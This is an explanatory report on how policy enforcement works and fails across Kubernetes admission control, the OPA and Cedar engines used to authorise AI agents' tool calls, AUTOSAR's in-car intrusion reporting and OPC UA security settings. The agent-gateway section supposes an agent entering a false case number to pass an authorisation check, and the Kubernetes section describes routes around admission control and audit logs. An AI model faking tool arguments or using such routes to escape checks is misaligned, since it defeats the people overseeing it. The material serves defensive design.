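Because admission control doesn't cover reads, it can't by itself enforce rules that depend on what someone has already read. One such rule is "nobody who has read the payroll password may start a pod with internet access". An admission controller can refuse the pod, but it never receives the request to read the password. Authorisation can forbid the read altogether, but that is a stricter rule. To enforce the original rule, a webhook would have to get a record of the read from another source, such as the audit log, and store it.

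A kubelet normally registers static pods with the API server so that administrators can find them in the usual lists. According to the Kubernetes guide to bypass risks, if admission control refuses a static pod, the kubelet still runs it but doesn't register it. The pod is then harder for administrators to find.

Direct commands to a kubelet leave no entry in the Kubernetes audit log either, so an investigator can't use the log to reconstruct them later. Someone with only `get` permission on `nodes/proxy` can run such commands in any container on the server, because some connections that execute commands begin as GET requests. An administrator could mistake this permission for read-only access.

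Most of these routes require access to a server, a powerful certificate or an unusual permission. An ordinary developer like Anna shouldn't have any of them, and most of the guide's advice is about making sure of that. Admission control is therefore a strong barrier against people who can only send requests to the API server, but not against somebody who has taken over a machine. It doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor run on every attempt, unless administrators close the other routes separately.

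The maintainers have also reduced what webhooks receive. Some requests to the API server only check whether a token is valid or whether a user has a permission. A faulty webhook that refused these requests could lock everyone out of the cluster. Since version 1.37, the API server no longer sends them to webhooks by default. Administrators can restore the old behaviour for about a year, and the maintainers say they will consider a permanent option for permission checks if people still need one.

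### Policies that nobody can delete through the API

Until 2026, an administrator with enough permissions could delete a policy against privileged containers, start a privileged container, and then restore the policy. No other policy set through the API could prevent this, because the API server exempted admission configuration from such policies. The exemption existed because a mistaken policy that blocked all policy changes would also block its own repair.

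New clusters had a related problem. The API server accepted requests before anyone had created the first policy, so no custom rules applied at first. The same could happen when administrators restored a cluster from a backup.

Version 1.36, which Kubernetes (2026) announced on 22 April, introduced an early, or "alpha", solution called manifest-based admission control. An operator saves policies as files on the API server's disk, and the server loads them before handling any requests. These policies can cover the admission configuration without the risk of a permanent lockout, because an operator can fix a bad policy by editing its file.

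The team published a policy that forbids anyone to change or delete admission policies labeled "protected". It checks for the label on the stored version, not on the new version in the request. Otherwise an administrator could remove the label with one request and delete the policy with the next.

Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* describes the drawbacks of keeping these policies independent of the cluster. The policies can't use settings stored in the cluster, and they can call a webhook only at a fixed web address. In a cluster with several API servers, operators have to copy the policy files to each one, or the servers will apply different rules. Users also can't list the policies through the API, so they may have trouble finding out which rule blocked their request. An invalid file prevents an API server from starting, but if someone introduces an error while the server is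 running, it keeps using the last valid version.

The feature stops people who have only API permissions from removing the policies, but anyone who can edit the files on the API server's disk still can. In a managed cloud service, the provider usually controls that disk, not the customer.

Kubernetes (2026) moved the feature to beta in version 1.37, on 26 August. It is now on by default but has no effect until an operator supplies policy files. Version 1.37 is still current in early December, and Kubernetes plans to release 1.38 on 16 December. Before declaring the feature stable, the maintainers want feedback from at least two organisations using it in production and at least two releases of stable use.

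### Why people left a working check switched off

These repairs took years. The maintainers first received a proposal for disk-based webhooks in April 2020, six years before the alpha release. PodSecurityPolicy's replacement became stable about six years after version 1.3. Maintainers can repair an interface that others depend on, but until they do, its users have to work around the gaps or accept them.

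PodSecurityPolicy also complicates the idea that rules go unenforced because information is missing. The `privileged` setting was in the request, and from version 1.3 the API server could refuse a pod because of it. According to the maintainers, administrators held back because they couldn't tell who had permission to do what, or what a new policy would break. The replacement offers far less choice, but an administrator can run it in `audit` mode for a few weeks and fix the programs that would have failed before it starts refusing pods.

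## What did Open Policy Agent make common, and what did it leave to others?

An admission webhook can run any code, so two teams in one company might write the same rule in different languages and put it in different programs. Open Policy Agent (OPA) gave them a common place to put it. OPA is a policy engine, software that checks whether the rules permit a described action. A separate enforcement point blocks the action if they don't.

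The program that needs a decision, called the host, sends OPA a description of the action in a structured format such as JSON. OPA evaluates it using rules written in a language called Rego and any other data the company has loaded, then returns a decision. The host has to act on that decision. The examples on OPA's website range from the roles a user needs to open a resource to the system calls a program may make. OPA can handle both because the fields in the description have no built-in meaning in OPA.

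### One rule and one missing field

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to $500. Before each refund, the host sends OPA this input:

```json
{"tool": "refund", "order": "12345", "amount": 450}
```

The shop's rule in Rego could be:

```rego
package shop

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "refund"
    input.amount <= 500
}
```

Both conditions hold, so `allow` is `true`. For a refund of $700 the second condition fails and OPA returns the default, `false`.

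Now suppose the host leaves out the amount:

```json
{"tool": "refund", "order": "12345"}
```

In Rego, a reference to a missing field is "undefined", and a rule with an undefined condition doesn't apply. OPA therefore refuses every refund. If the shop deleted the condition on the amount, OPA would allow every refund. No Rego rule can express the $500 limit, because refunds of $50 and $5,000 on the same order now give OPA the same input. The shop could load its order prices into OPA and refuse refunds on orders above $500, but that would also block a $20 refund on an expensive order.

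The missing field would have had the opposite effect if the shop had written a prohibition instead:

```rego
deny if input.amount > 500
```

Without an amount, `deny` is undefined too. A host that carries out everything OPA doesn't deny would then pay any sum.

### How widely OPA spread

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the non-profit that hosts Kubernetes, accepted OPA at its entry level, the sandbox, in April 2018 and promoted it to incubation a year later. CNCF (2021) announced on 4 February 2021 that OPA had reached its highest level, graduated.

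By then, according to Open Policy Agent, people and automated systems had downloaded its container image more than 39 million times. CNCF also cited a survey of over 150 organisations, in which 91% were using OPA at some stage between testing and production. The respondents were OPA users, so the survey can't show what share of the industry had adopted the engine. Their most common uses were checking configurations, as in Kubernetes admission control, and controlling access to APIs.

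At the end of 2023, Open Policy Agent (OPA) had 2,700 contributors from over 450 companies, including people who had only filed bugs or joined discussions. About 2,000 repositories written in Go built on it. The maintainers had kept Rego, OPA's policy language, so stable that nearly any rule from the previous eight years still worked. Version 1.0, released a year later, made parts of the syntax stricter but came with tools to convert old rules. OPA had never prescribed what a host should put in the input, so the maintainers had no input format to keep stable or convert.

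### Gatekeeper, Kyverno and Cedar

Gatekeeper connects OPA to Kubernetes as an admission webhook. One person writes a rule in Rego as a template, leaving blanks for details such as the list of approved sources for container images, and other administrators fill in the blanks without learning Rego. Gatekeeper reached general availability in the year before OPA graduated, and gained a dry-run mode, which PodSecurityPolicy had lacked. It can also find violations older than the rule by checking objects already in the cluster, but it only reports these violations.

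Kyverno does the same job, but its developers originally built it for Kubernetes alone. Its policies are Kubernetes objects written in YAML, the format that administrators already use. The conditions in newer policies are in CEL, a language that the API server also uses. Kyverno can create objects as well as refuse or change them. For instance, it can add a default network rule to every new namespace.

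Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar for authorisation in applications generally. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a principal (usually a user) on a resource, under conditions that can depend on further context. The refund limit would be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, and one matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`. It has no loops or regular expressions, which makes some rules awkward to write but all of them easier to analyse. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that turns policies into logical formulas that an automated solver can always solve. People can therefore compare two versions of a policy across every possible request, whereas testing covers only the requests someone thought to try.

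AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a shop that offers a discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders above 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the policy look stricter. Cedar's analysis reports the new version as more permissive.

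However, the solver cannot check a policy against what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its sample policy permits only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A check for logical errors would not catch this, because the policy does not contradict itself.

| | OPA | Kyverno | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Rego, for queries over nested data | YAML, with conditions in CEL | `permit` and `forbid` policies |
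| Checking rules before use | tests on sample inputs, syntax and type checks | tests on sample objects | also proofs covering all possible requests |
| Where it usually runs | a separate server, or inside the host | a Kubernetes cluster | inside an application or gateway |

*Cedar* (2024), a paper by the language's developers, reports that Cedar runs much faster than Rego. It also reports that Cedar's policies are at least as readable as Rego's, though it describes that finding as subjective.

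### What agent products send to the engine

Several products now call one of these engines before an agent's tool runs. Most are gateways, which are servers between agents and tools that can log, route or refuse the traffic between them. Affinidi's *OPA policy input reference* and Strata's *OPA Authorization* describe gateways that use OPA. TrueFoundry supports OPA and also offers Cedar for tool calls.

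AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore, its service for running agents. Docker's *MCP policy reference* covers a gateway for agents in sandboxes, and Stacklok's *Authorization policy reference* covers ToolHive, which runs tool servers. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a check inside the agent's harness.

| Product | Engine | What it sends about a tool call |
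|---|---|---|
| Affinidi | OPA | tool name, arguments, claims from the caller's login token, connection name and ID, protocol, HTTP method and path, IP address |
| Strata | OPA | requested resource, agent's identity, HTTP headers including the login token |
| TrueFoundry | OPA (Cedar also available) | request, user's identity and metadata, stage of the check, fields the customer adds |
| AWS AgentCore | Cedar | user, token claims, tool name, gateway, arguments |
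| Docker | Cedar | tool name, server, hints about what the tool does, arguments, time |
| Stacklok ToolHive | Cedar | user, groups, token claims, tool name, server, hints, simple arguments |
| Strands Agents | Cedar | user, tool name, arguments, hour, number of successful calls to that tool, fields the developer adds |

Token claims are statements about the user, such as a name or role, that come from the company's login system. None of the lists has a standard field for an action's purpose, although TrueFoundry and Strands let users add their own fields.

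OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, works from different facts because it checks network connections. Its proxy evaluates the destination and the program trying to connect, according to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces per-binary network restrictions* (2026). In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (November 2026) gave the ability to compare policies as one reason for adopting Cedar there. AWS has since gone further with a new service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break company policies, as Pogorelec reported on 2 December 2026 in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*.

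### Was the engine the chokepoint, or the description?

There is a good case that the engine matters, because a company that writes all its rules in one language can't enforce a rule that the language can't express, whatever the host sends. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies as a limitation for agents whose permissions depend on the order of their actions. One example is the rule against sending outside email after reading a customer record.

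AWS responded with a second language, Dogwood, which it had made open source by August 2026, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains that every Cedar policy is also valid in Dogwood, which adds conditions on what happened earlier in a session. AWS made this repair quickly, about five months after it published *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) on 3 March. But it controlled the language, the engine and the gateway, so it didn't have to wait for anyone else.

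An engine without memory can enforce some rules about the past if the host keeps the necessary records. Strands counts the successful calls to each tool and passes the count to the engine, so an ordinary Cedar policy can limit how many emails an agent sends. Dogwood also depends on the history it receives. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a rule covers only the history of one "policy session", so such a rule would miss a leak spread over two sessions, just as the two-state automaton did.

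Switching engines is also easier than changing what a host sends. TrueFoundry's customers can choose between OPA and Cedar, and Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* describes a gateway that can pass decisions to whatever engine the customer runs.

Affinidi's gateway runs one kind of policy on requests in general and another on individual tool calls. Only the request policy can receive the result of checking an agent against a trust registry, and only the tool-call policy receives the caller's IP address. Suppose a company wants to let trusted agents connect from anywhere and other agents only from its office. Neither policy can enforce that rule, because it depends on both the registry result and the address. Rego could express the rule in one line if both fields were in the same input.

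Documentation sometimes attributes a limit to the policy engine when the host created it. ToolHive reduces any argument that contains a list or a nested object to a flag showing that the argument was present. Stacklok says this is because Cedar can't represent such arguments directly. But ToolHive itself converts nested data from login tokens into Cedar records, and AWS's Cedar discount policy checks a list of product types in a tool's arguments. Before a ToolHive customer could use that discount policy, ToolHive would have to change how it passes arguments to Cedar.

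Hosts also decide what happens when something goes wrong. Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error, so if a `forbid` fails, a `permit` can still let the action through. ToolHive instead refuses a call if a missing hint causes an error. Docker's gateway leaves malformed arguments out of the description, so a `forbid` that depends on them doesn't block the call. TrueFoundry's documentation gives contradictory defaults for an OPA server that can't be reached, with the request allowed in one passage and blocked in another, so its customers should choose a setting themselves.

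The description the host sends therefore seems to be a more common limit than the engine, though documentation can't show how often companies have needed a missing field. The engine matters most when someone wants to prove what a large set of policies allows, because the host can't add that ability by sending more data.

### Towards a standard description

OPA left every host to define its own input. AuthZEN, a newer specification finalised in January 2026, is meant to make those inputs more alike. It standardises how an enforcement point requests a decision from an engine, using four parts: subject, action, resource and context.

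*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes that a tool's definition contain a mapping from the tool's arguments and the login token to the subject, action, resource and context that the policy engine receives. In its example, an agent looks up a customer for a user called Alice. The subject is Alice, the action is the name of the lookup tool, and the resource is the customer's number. The context holds the agent's identity and the number of the case the agent is working on.

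The draft requires the context to include an agent's identity when the agent acts autonomously. The case number is this tool's own addition and partly indicates the agent's purpose. A company could use it to let agents open a customer's record only while working on that customer's case.

But the case number is an argument, so the language model chooses it. In explaining why it chose Cedar, AWS distinguishes the claims in a login token, which a model can't alter, from the arguments of a tool call, which the model generates. An agent seeking a record for some other reason could enter any case number. To catch this, the engine would need to know which cases are open and which customers they concern. Baran (2026) points out in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* that AuthZEN deliberately leaves open how an engine gets such facts and where the enforcement point should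 be.

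## What did AUTOSAR make it possible to check inside a car?

OPA's developers let every host describe its actions in its own way. In 2003, carmakers and their suppliers took the opposite approach and began to specify in detail how a car's software components should connect. Their partnership and its specifications are both called AUTOSAR (Automotive Open System Architecture).

### Why carmakers wanted common software

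Electronic control units are the small computers that run a car's brakes, airbags, windows and other functions. In AUTOSAR's anniversary book, *Enabling Continuous Innovations* (2023), Günter Reichart, a former BMW vice president and a founder of AUTOSAR, says that around 2002 each company wrote its own software for particular hardware. If a chip went out of production just before a new car went into production, engineers had to adapt the software to another chip quickly. Combining units from several suppliers caused many errors and required extensive testing. *Achievements and Exploitation of the AUTOSAR Development Partnership* (2006) also mentions the growing resources companies spent on adapting existing solutions to different environments.

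BMW's electronics division proposed standard software between the chip and the car's functions. Critics feared it would raise costs and remove the competitive advantage companies got from their own solutions. BMW nevertheless persuaded Bosch and then others, and in September 2003 six companies announced the AUTOSAR partnership, according to The Auto Channel's *Automotive industry to establish new open standard for electronic architecture* (2003). They planned to cooperate on the standard and compete on the products that implemented it.

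AUTOSAR published its first specifications in 2005. Its chairperson, Thomas Rüping, wrote in the anniversary book that it took about ten years from the launch to gain a significant share of the market, but that almost all microcontroller-based control units now use the standard. AUTOSAR calls the standard a "de-facto open industry standard".

### Components, ports and basic software

AUTOSAR's original design, now called the Classic Platform, has three layers. Application components contain the car's functions. Basic software does the work that many control units need, such as sending messages, storing data and recording faults. The runtime environment, between these two layers, carries requests between components, or from a component to the basic software. Components don't address the chip directly, so engineers can change the chip and keep the components.

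ALTEN Polska's *Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2025) gives the example of a component that controls a car's electric windows. Other components reach it through ports, which are connection points that engineers declare in advance. In simplified notation, the declaration for a window switch might look like this:

```
interface WindowControl:
    Move(direction)        direction is UP, DOWN or STOP

WindowComponent   provides port Window, of type WindowControl
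SwitchComponent   requires port Window, of type WindowControl
```

A tool uses this declaration to generate the code that connects the two components. The switch component gets a function such as `Rte_Call_Window_Move(UP)`, but none for unlocking the door, because nobody declared a port for that.

The declaration also limits which rules the window component can enforce. Suppose the carmaker wants it to ignore the rear switches when the child lock is on. `Move` carries a direction but not which switch was pressed, so a request from the back seat looks the same as one from the driver. An engineer would have to add a field to `Move` or give each switch its own port, and the window component would also need a port for the child lock's state.

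Ports restrict only the requests that go through the runtime environment. They can't contain an attacker who has taken over the whole control unit and can run other code on it.

### One security event, from the sensor to the analyst

In November 2020 AUTOSAR added a standard way for software in the car to report possible attacks. Its central part is the Intrusion Detection System Manager. A presentation by the software supplier Elektrobit, *Intrusion Detection System Manager (IdsM)* (Galbraith and Iliescu, 2023), describes an arrangement with one manager in each control unit and one reporter for the whole vehicle.

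Suppose an attacker sends forged messages over the car's internal network. The module that authenticates messages finds an invalid code in one of them. It acts as a security sensor and reports an event to the manager. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Intrusion Detection System* (2025) allows four pieces of information in the report:

```
event type:     message authentication failed
context data:   optional details for later analysis
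timestamp:      optional
count:          optional
```

The manager puts the event in a buffer and applies any filters configured for the control unit. An event that passes is called "qualified", and the manager can store it in a separate memory in the control unit, send it to the reporter, or both. The reporter typically adds details such as the car's location, and can pass the event to a security operations centre, where specialists examine events from many cars. AUTOSAR does not specify the reporter, so each carmaker has to decide how it works and what it sends out of the car.

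An event can disappear, or lose detail, at several stages. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager* (2024) describes them for the Classic Platform:

| Stage | What the manager can discard |
|---|---|
| Buffer | the new event or the least severe one, if the buffer is full |
| Reporting mode | all events of a type, or only their context data |
| Block state | events that occur while the control unit is in a chosen state |
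| Sampling | all but every *n*th event |
| Aggregation | separate reports, which it merges into one with a count |
| Threshold | events that don't occur often enough within a set time |
| Rate and traffic limits | events above a set number or amount of data |

Together, these filters can mislead an analyst. Suppose the authentication module reports twelve forged messages within one second, each as a separate event. If the manager samples every third event, it keeps the first, fourth, seventh and tenth. If it then aggregates events over that second, it produces one event with a count of four. Ten or eleven forged messages would have produced the same count. An analyst who doesn't know about the sampling would underestimate the attack.

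AUTOSAR allows for the manager losing some events, because a control unit has little memory and reports share limited network space with the car's other messages. The manager can use a reserved buffer to report that its other buffers are full. An analyst then knows that events are missing, but only if somebody has configured the warning.

Each car's developers choose the filters. AUTOSAR's requirements repeatedly leave these choices to a "project specific security analysis", and diagnostic tools can change an event type's reporting mode later. Carmakers and suppliers can also define their own event types without waiting for AUTOSAR to standardise them. Galbraith and Iliescu show that about half of the available identification numbers are reserved for these custom types.

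However, the manager cannot interpret the context data. If the authentication module reports forged brake messages and forged radio messages as the same event type, and they differ only in their context data, no filter can keep one and discard the other.

The manager also doesn't stop anything. Other software, such as the module that checks whether messages are authentic or a firewall in the car's network, has to block the forged message. People outside the car investigate the events and develop a response, which may reach the car as a software update.

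### What UN Regulation 155 requires

To sell cars in many countries, a carmaker needs type approval, an official permission for a vehicle model. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of that approval in the countries that apply it. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must implement measures to "detect and prevent cyber-attacks against vehicles of the vehicle type", support its own monitoring, and "provide data forensic capability to enable analysis of attempted or successful cyber-attacks".

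Monitoring has to be "continual" and include vehicles already on the road. The manufacturer must be able to use data and logs from vehicles to find attacks, while respecting the privacy rights of owners and drivers. Approval authorities check the manufacturer's documents and test a vehicle, focusing on the risks the manufacturer rated as high in its assessment.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that both regulations rely on audits. Manufacturers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved. A manufacturer therefore has to show how it finds and treats risks, as well as what a finished car does.

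### Did the regulation lead to the manager?

The timing and the manager's function make a connection between it and Regulation 155 plausible. GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity* (2020) dates the proposal for the regulation to 20 April 2020, and AUTOSAR published its first specifications for the manager on 30 November. The manager collects and stores the kind of data that the regulation expects a manufacturer to analyse.

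AUTOSAR gives a different reason in its documents. In its release announcement, it called the manager "an additional important security control" and did not mention a regulation. Its requirements document derives the manager's functions from technical uses such as collecting, filtering and storing events, and doesn't cite the regulation either. *AUTOSAR Adaptive*, a trade article, says the manager was added because security needs to be managed throughout a vehicle's life.

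The work was also fairly advanced by the time of the release. According to MONOist's *AUTOSARの最新リリース「R20-11」に盛り込まれた新コンセプト(後編)*, a Japanese trade article, AUTOSAR listed the manager as "partially validated", while the other 15 new concepts in that release were still drafts. Some of this work may have begun before April 2020, but that wouldn't rule out an influence, because the April proposal replaced an earlier one that AUTOSAR's members could have known about.

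These documents show that the two coincided, but not that one caused the other. Records of why AUTOSAR's members first proposed the manager could settle the question.

There is better evidence that the law later gave companies a reason to install such systems. In a presentation on firewalls inside cars, the automotive software company ETAS (2023) listed UNECE and Chinese legislation among the reasons for needing them. Kalli Valappil, Vogel and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *Advanced IDPS Architecture for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that Regulation 155 requires intrusion detection.

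### Did AUTOSAR become a rule?

AUTOSAR became a rule in the sense that, if a carmaker's other control units use AUTOSAR interfaces, a supplier with a different design has to adapt that design or risk losing the sale. This pressure applies only to how software connects.

Carmakers were under no comparable pressure to make every car report attacks. A control unit can follow AUTOSAR even with reporting switched off for every event type. Galbraith and Iliescu also list local storage, timestamps and signatures on events as optional. AUTOSAR's wide adoption therefore doesn't show that most cars use the manager, or use it well.

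The regulation requires manufacturers to achieve a result, and its main text never mentions AUTOSAR. A manufacturer can use another system if it persuades the approval authority that the system detects attacks and provides the necessary data. A manufacturer that installs AUTOSAR's manager but configures it to discard nearly everything may fail to meet the requirement. The regulation comes closer to prescribing a technical design for cryptography, where manufacturers must follow "consensus standards" or justify a different choice.

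Industry standards alone had not secured diagnostic functions, which let workshops read and change a control unit's settings. *Cybersecurity Evaluation of Automotive E/E Architectures* (Ring, Frkat and Schmiedecker, 2018) reported from an industry survey that companies rarely implemented the protections that standards required for critical diagnostic functions. Intrusion detection was rare even in plans for near-future cars. The survey predates both the manager and the regulation, so it can't show which made more difference afterwards.

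Regulators may eventually approve components separately. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group was developing ways to do this in May 2026 but had not settled how far it would apply to Regulations 155 and 156.

### Events without a verdict

Kalli Valappil and colleagues at Bosch and the Technical University of Munich point out that the manager can buffer and filter security events but can't confirm that an intruder is present. AUTOSAR's specification describes the same limit and leaves identification to other systems, such as the security operations centre. An authentication failure, for example, might come from an attack or a fault, and the manager can't determine which.

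The second weakness is that AUTOSAR doesn't isolate the manager from other applications on the same control unit. An attacker who takes over one of those applications may be able to interfere with the manager and its reports. In that case, the manager would not meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

The team uses an earlier attack on a Tesla to show why single events aren't enough. Security researchers set up a false Wi-Fi access point, exploited a flaw in the car's browser and gained full control of its operating system. They replaced the software on a gateway between the car's networks, which was possible because the gateway checked only the new file's name. From there they could send messages that affected the brakes and steering. Each step might leave a trace, but an analyst would have to connect the traces to recognise the attack.

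Kalli Valappil and colleagues propose moving detection into a part of the processor that the hardware separates from ordinary applications. Software there would compare qualified events with known attack patterns and send its findings out of the car, even if the attacker controlled everything else on the unit. The design works only if the attacker cannot enter the protected part.

The team tested only part of this design, in a virtual Linux system. The prototype blocked unauthorised programs and several attempts to exploit memory errors the team had planted. The protections against memory errors increased processing time by roughly 10% to 28%, depending on the method. The team did not reproduce the full Tesla attack or test the complete design in a car. They warn that a small microcontroller may lack the computing power for these protections, so the design is better suited to the larger computers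 that connect a car to the outside world.

AUTOSAR has made smaller improvements to its own system. In November 2024 it introduced severity levels, so a full buffer can discard the least serious event first. A year later, AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Protocol* (2025) added message authentication codes, giving recipients another way to check that an event is genuine. Neither change lets the manager confirm an intrusion.

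### Open-source vehicle platforms

Rüping wrote in 2023 that AUTOSAR planned to start open-source projects alongside its specifications. He expected shared code to speed up development and make the specifications less ambiguous, though he wanted specifications to remain central for safety-critical software.

Eclipse S-CORE is a project of the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. Carmakers and suppliers in the project start with the code, developing a common software base for a car's more powerful computers. If that base includes a way to report security events, a researcher can read the code to see exactly what happens to an event. With a supplier's closed implementation of AUTOSAR, the researcher would have to take this partly on trust.

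But a carmaker can still add private code and choose its own settings, so reading the common code won't reveal which events a particular car model discards or what its reporter sends to the manufacturer. S-CORE is also aimed at larger computers, so it doesn't directly replace AUTOSAR's Classic Platform in the many small control units elsewhere in the car.

### What an approval authority can find out

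Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to report its monitoring results at least once a year, including relevant information on new attacks. If the report is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which puts the approval of its vehicles at risk.

If a filter discards the only trace of an attempted attack, even an honest manufacturer will omit the attack from its annual report, because it won't know the attack happened. Neither the regulation nor AUTOSAR prescribes the filter settings, so an authority can't infer them from a manufacturer's use of the standard. It would have to inspect the settings for the car model in question, or attack a test car and check which events reach the analysts.

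## What happened when OPC UA made security available but optional?

Carmakers choose the settings that determine what AUTOSAR's software reports, and factory owners make many of the comparable choices in their plants. OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture) is a standard that lets industrial machines and software from different manufacturers exchange data and commands. It came out in 2008 with encryption, logins and separate permissions for each data item, but owners could leave most of this protection off. Internet scans later found thousands of devices running without it.

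In a bottling plant, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller might open the valves and read the sensors. Operators monitor it from a control room, and other software uses its data to plan production. Many factories still send this data over older protocols. One of them, Modbus, dates from 1979 and has no built-in authentication or encryption, as Pinto notes in *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot*, a study by the security company Bitsight. That mattered less when factory networks were not connected to the internet.

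### One connection, step by step

Suppose the control-room software needs to change how full the machine fills each bottle. The controller is the server, and the software is the client.

The client first requests a list of endpoints, which are the ways of connecting that the server offers. Anyone who can reach the server can get this list without logging in. Slightly simplified, it might look like this:

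```
endpoint   security mode     security policy    login
1          None              None               anonymous
2          Sign              Basic256Sha256     password
3          SignAndEncrypt    Basic256Sha256     password or certificate
```

The security mode determines how messages are protected. `Sign` lets the receiver detect forged or altered messages, `SignAndEncrypt` also hides their contents, and `None` does neither. The security policy specifies the cryptographic methods. In 2020 there were six policies, and official guidance recommended three of them. Of the other three, one was `None`, and the OPC Foundation, the industry body that publishes the standard, had deprecated two in 2017 because they relied on SHA-1, an outdated method.

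The client chooses an endpoint and opens a secure channel. Unless the policy is `None`, the two programs identify themselves with certificates and then agree on keys. The server can refuse a client whose certificate it doesn't trust. The user then logs in over this channel, or connects anonymously if the server allows it.

The server represents each sensor value, setting and function as a "node", and it can check every read, write or function call against the user's permissions for that node. An operator might be allowed to read the fill level but not change it. But the OPC Foundation lets each server implement all, part or none of its standard system of roles and permissions.

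The standard also supports an audit trail. The client logs an action and sends the log entry's number with the request, and the server records that number in its own log. An investigator can then trace a changed fill level back to the program that requested it, even if the request passed through several servers.

### What the scans found

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had examined OPC UA and judged its design secure. In *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020) investigated whether server owners used OPC UA's security features. Every week from February to August 2020, they scanned all IPv4 addresses (the older, still common type of internet address) for servers on OPC UA's standard port. They excluded servers that only direct clients to other servers and assessed the remaining 1,114.

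They found security deficiencies in 92% of these servers. On 24% of the servers, `None` was the only mode, so no client could connect securely. Another 25% offered nothing better than a deprecated policy. About 35% had adequate settings but used certificates with weaker cryptography than those settings called for. The 92% also includes servers whose only deficiency was letting anonymous users in. Of the 564 servers that offered a strong policy, only 16 refused everything weaker.

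The team could enter 493 servers, 44% of the total, without a password. They classed 295 of these as production systems and 42 as test systems, and couldn't classify the rest. A third of the open servers let anonymous users write to more than a tenth of their nodes. The writable nodes included one named `rSetFillLevel`. The researchers never tried to change anything, and none of the functions appeared, from their names, to move a machine directly. But some parking systems exposed number plates and surveillance video.

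Bitsight ran a newer scan from June 2024 to June 2025 and found 14,220 devices in 99 countries. Of these, 11,206 listed their security modes, and 80.26% of those supported `None`.

| | Dahlmanns and colleagues, August 2020 | Pinto, June 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices assessed | 1,114 | 14,220, of which 11,206 listed their modes |
| Offered only `None` | 24% | 29% of those that listed modes |
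| Offered only `None` or deprecated policies | 49% | 74% of those that listed policies |
| Let anonymous users in | 44% | 51.74% |

The table doesn't show that security got worse or that the number of exposed devices grew thirteenfold, because the counts used different methods. The 2020 figures come from a single week's scan, whereas Bitsight counted every distinct device it found in a year. Pinto also doesn't mention leaving out servers that only direct clients elsewhere.

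Some of the devices in Bitsight's data were probably decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers. Pinto suspects that many of the 804 devices running two open-source OPC UA libraries were decoys. Excluding all 804 would only lower the share with anonymous access to about 49%, though the rest may include decoys that are harder to recognise.

A device can also support an insecure mode without using it. Pinto writes in the introduction that 80.26% of devices "transmit data in plaintext", but the scan showed only that they would accept a plaintext connection. Their usual clients may always choose encryption. The 3,229 devices that offered only `None` are stronger evidence of plaintext use, because their clients had no alternative. Still, leaving `None` available is risky, because an attacker who can alter the list of endpoints may trick a client into choosing it.

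Neither scan covered devices that can't be reached from the internet, and these may be the majority. Several large manufacturers advise customers not to connect such equipment directly to the internet, so the scans mainly found servers whose owners had ignored that advice. Owners who follow it may configure their servers more carefully, or they may rely on the firewall and leave everything behind it open.

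Few of the exposed devices kept the records an investigator would need. Among the 7,358 that allowed anonymous access, only 5.10% reported that auditing was enabled. Another 61% reported that it was disabled, and the rest gave no status.

### Was optional security the price of adoption?

A factory can't replace all its machines at once. If a new controller rejected every insecure connection, it couldn't exchange data with an older control system that didn't support certificates. In *Setting OPCua Security policy to #NONE?*, on a forum for users of PLCnext industrial controllers, Mike described a customer with this problem and asked how to lower the server's security. A standard that banned insecure connections might have lost customers to protocols with no security at all.

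The OPC Foundation's documents are consistent with this argument. Its security model describes the protections as being for the owner's "optional use", so that each owner can meet its own "security and economic requirements". For example, two programs on the same computer face fewer threats than two in different cities, and a plant whose temperature readings needn't be secret may need only signed messages.

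The OPC Foundation also took small devices into account. Version 1.04 of the standard defined feature sets, called profiles, for different kinds of product. Every server had to support `None`, but a real security policy was compulsory only in the profile for devices with more than 50 megabytes of memory, so a chip-sized sensor could meet its profile without one. This made the standard easier to implement in simple products, but the documents can't show how many manufacturers would have rejected a stricter version.

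Dahlmanns and colleagues replied that protocols should be secure by default as well as by design. Old equipment is a good reason to let an administrator allow an insecure connection for one machine, but not for a new server to accept such connections from everyone. It also doesn't explain why 71 servers in their scan required secure communication but let anyone in without a password.

Product design can make the safer choice easier. In the configuration tool that Autonomy Logic's *Security Profiles* describes, choosing any policy other than `None` automatically turns on signing and encryption and disables anonymous login. Mike found the server he wanted to open up harder to change than he expected, because it still rejected `None` after he had turned off user authentication.

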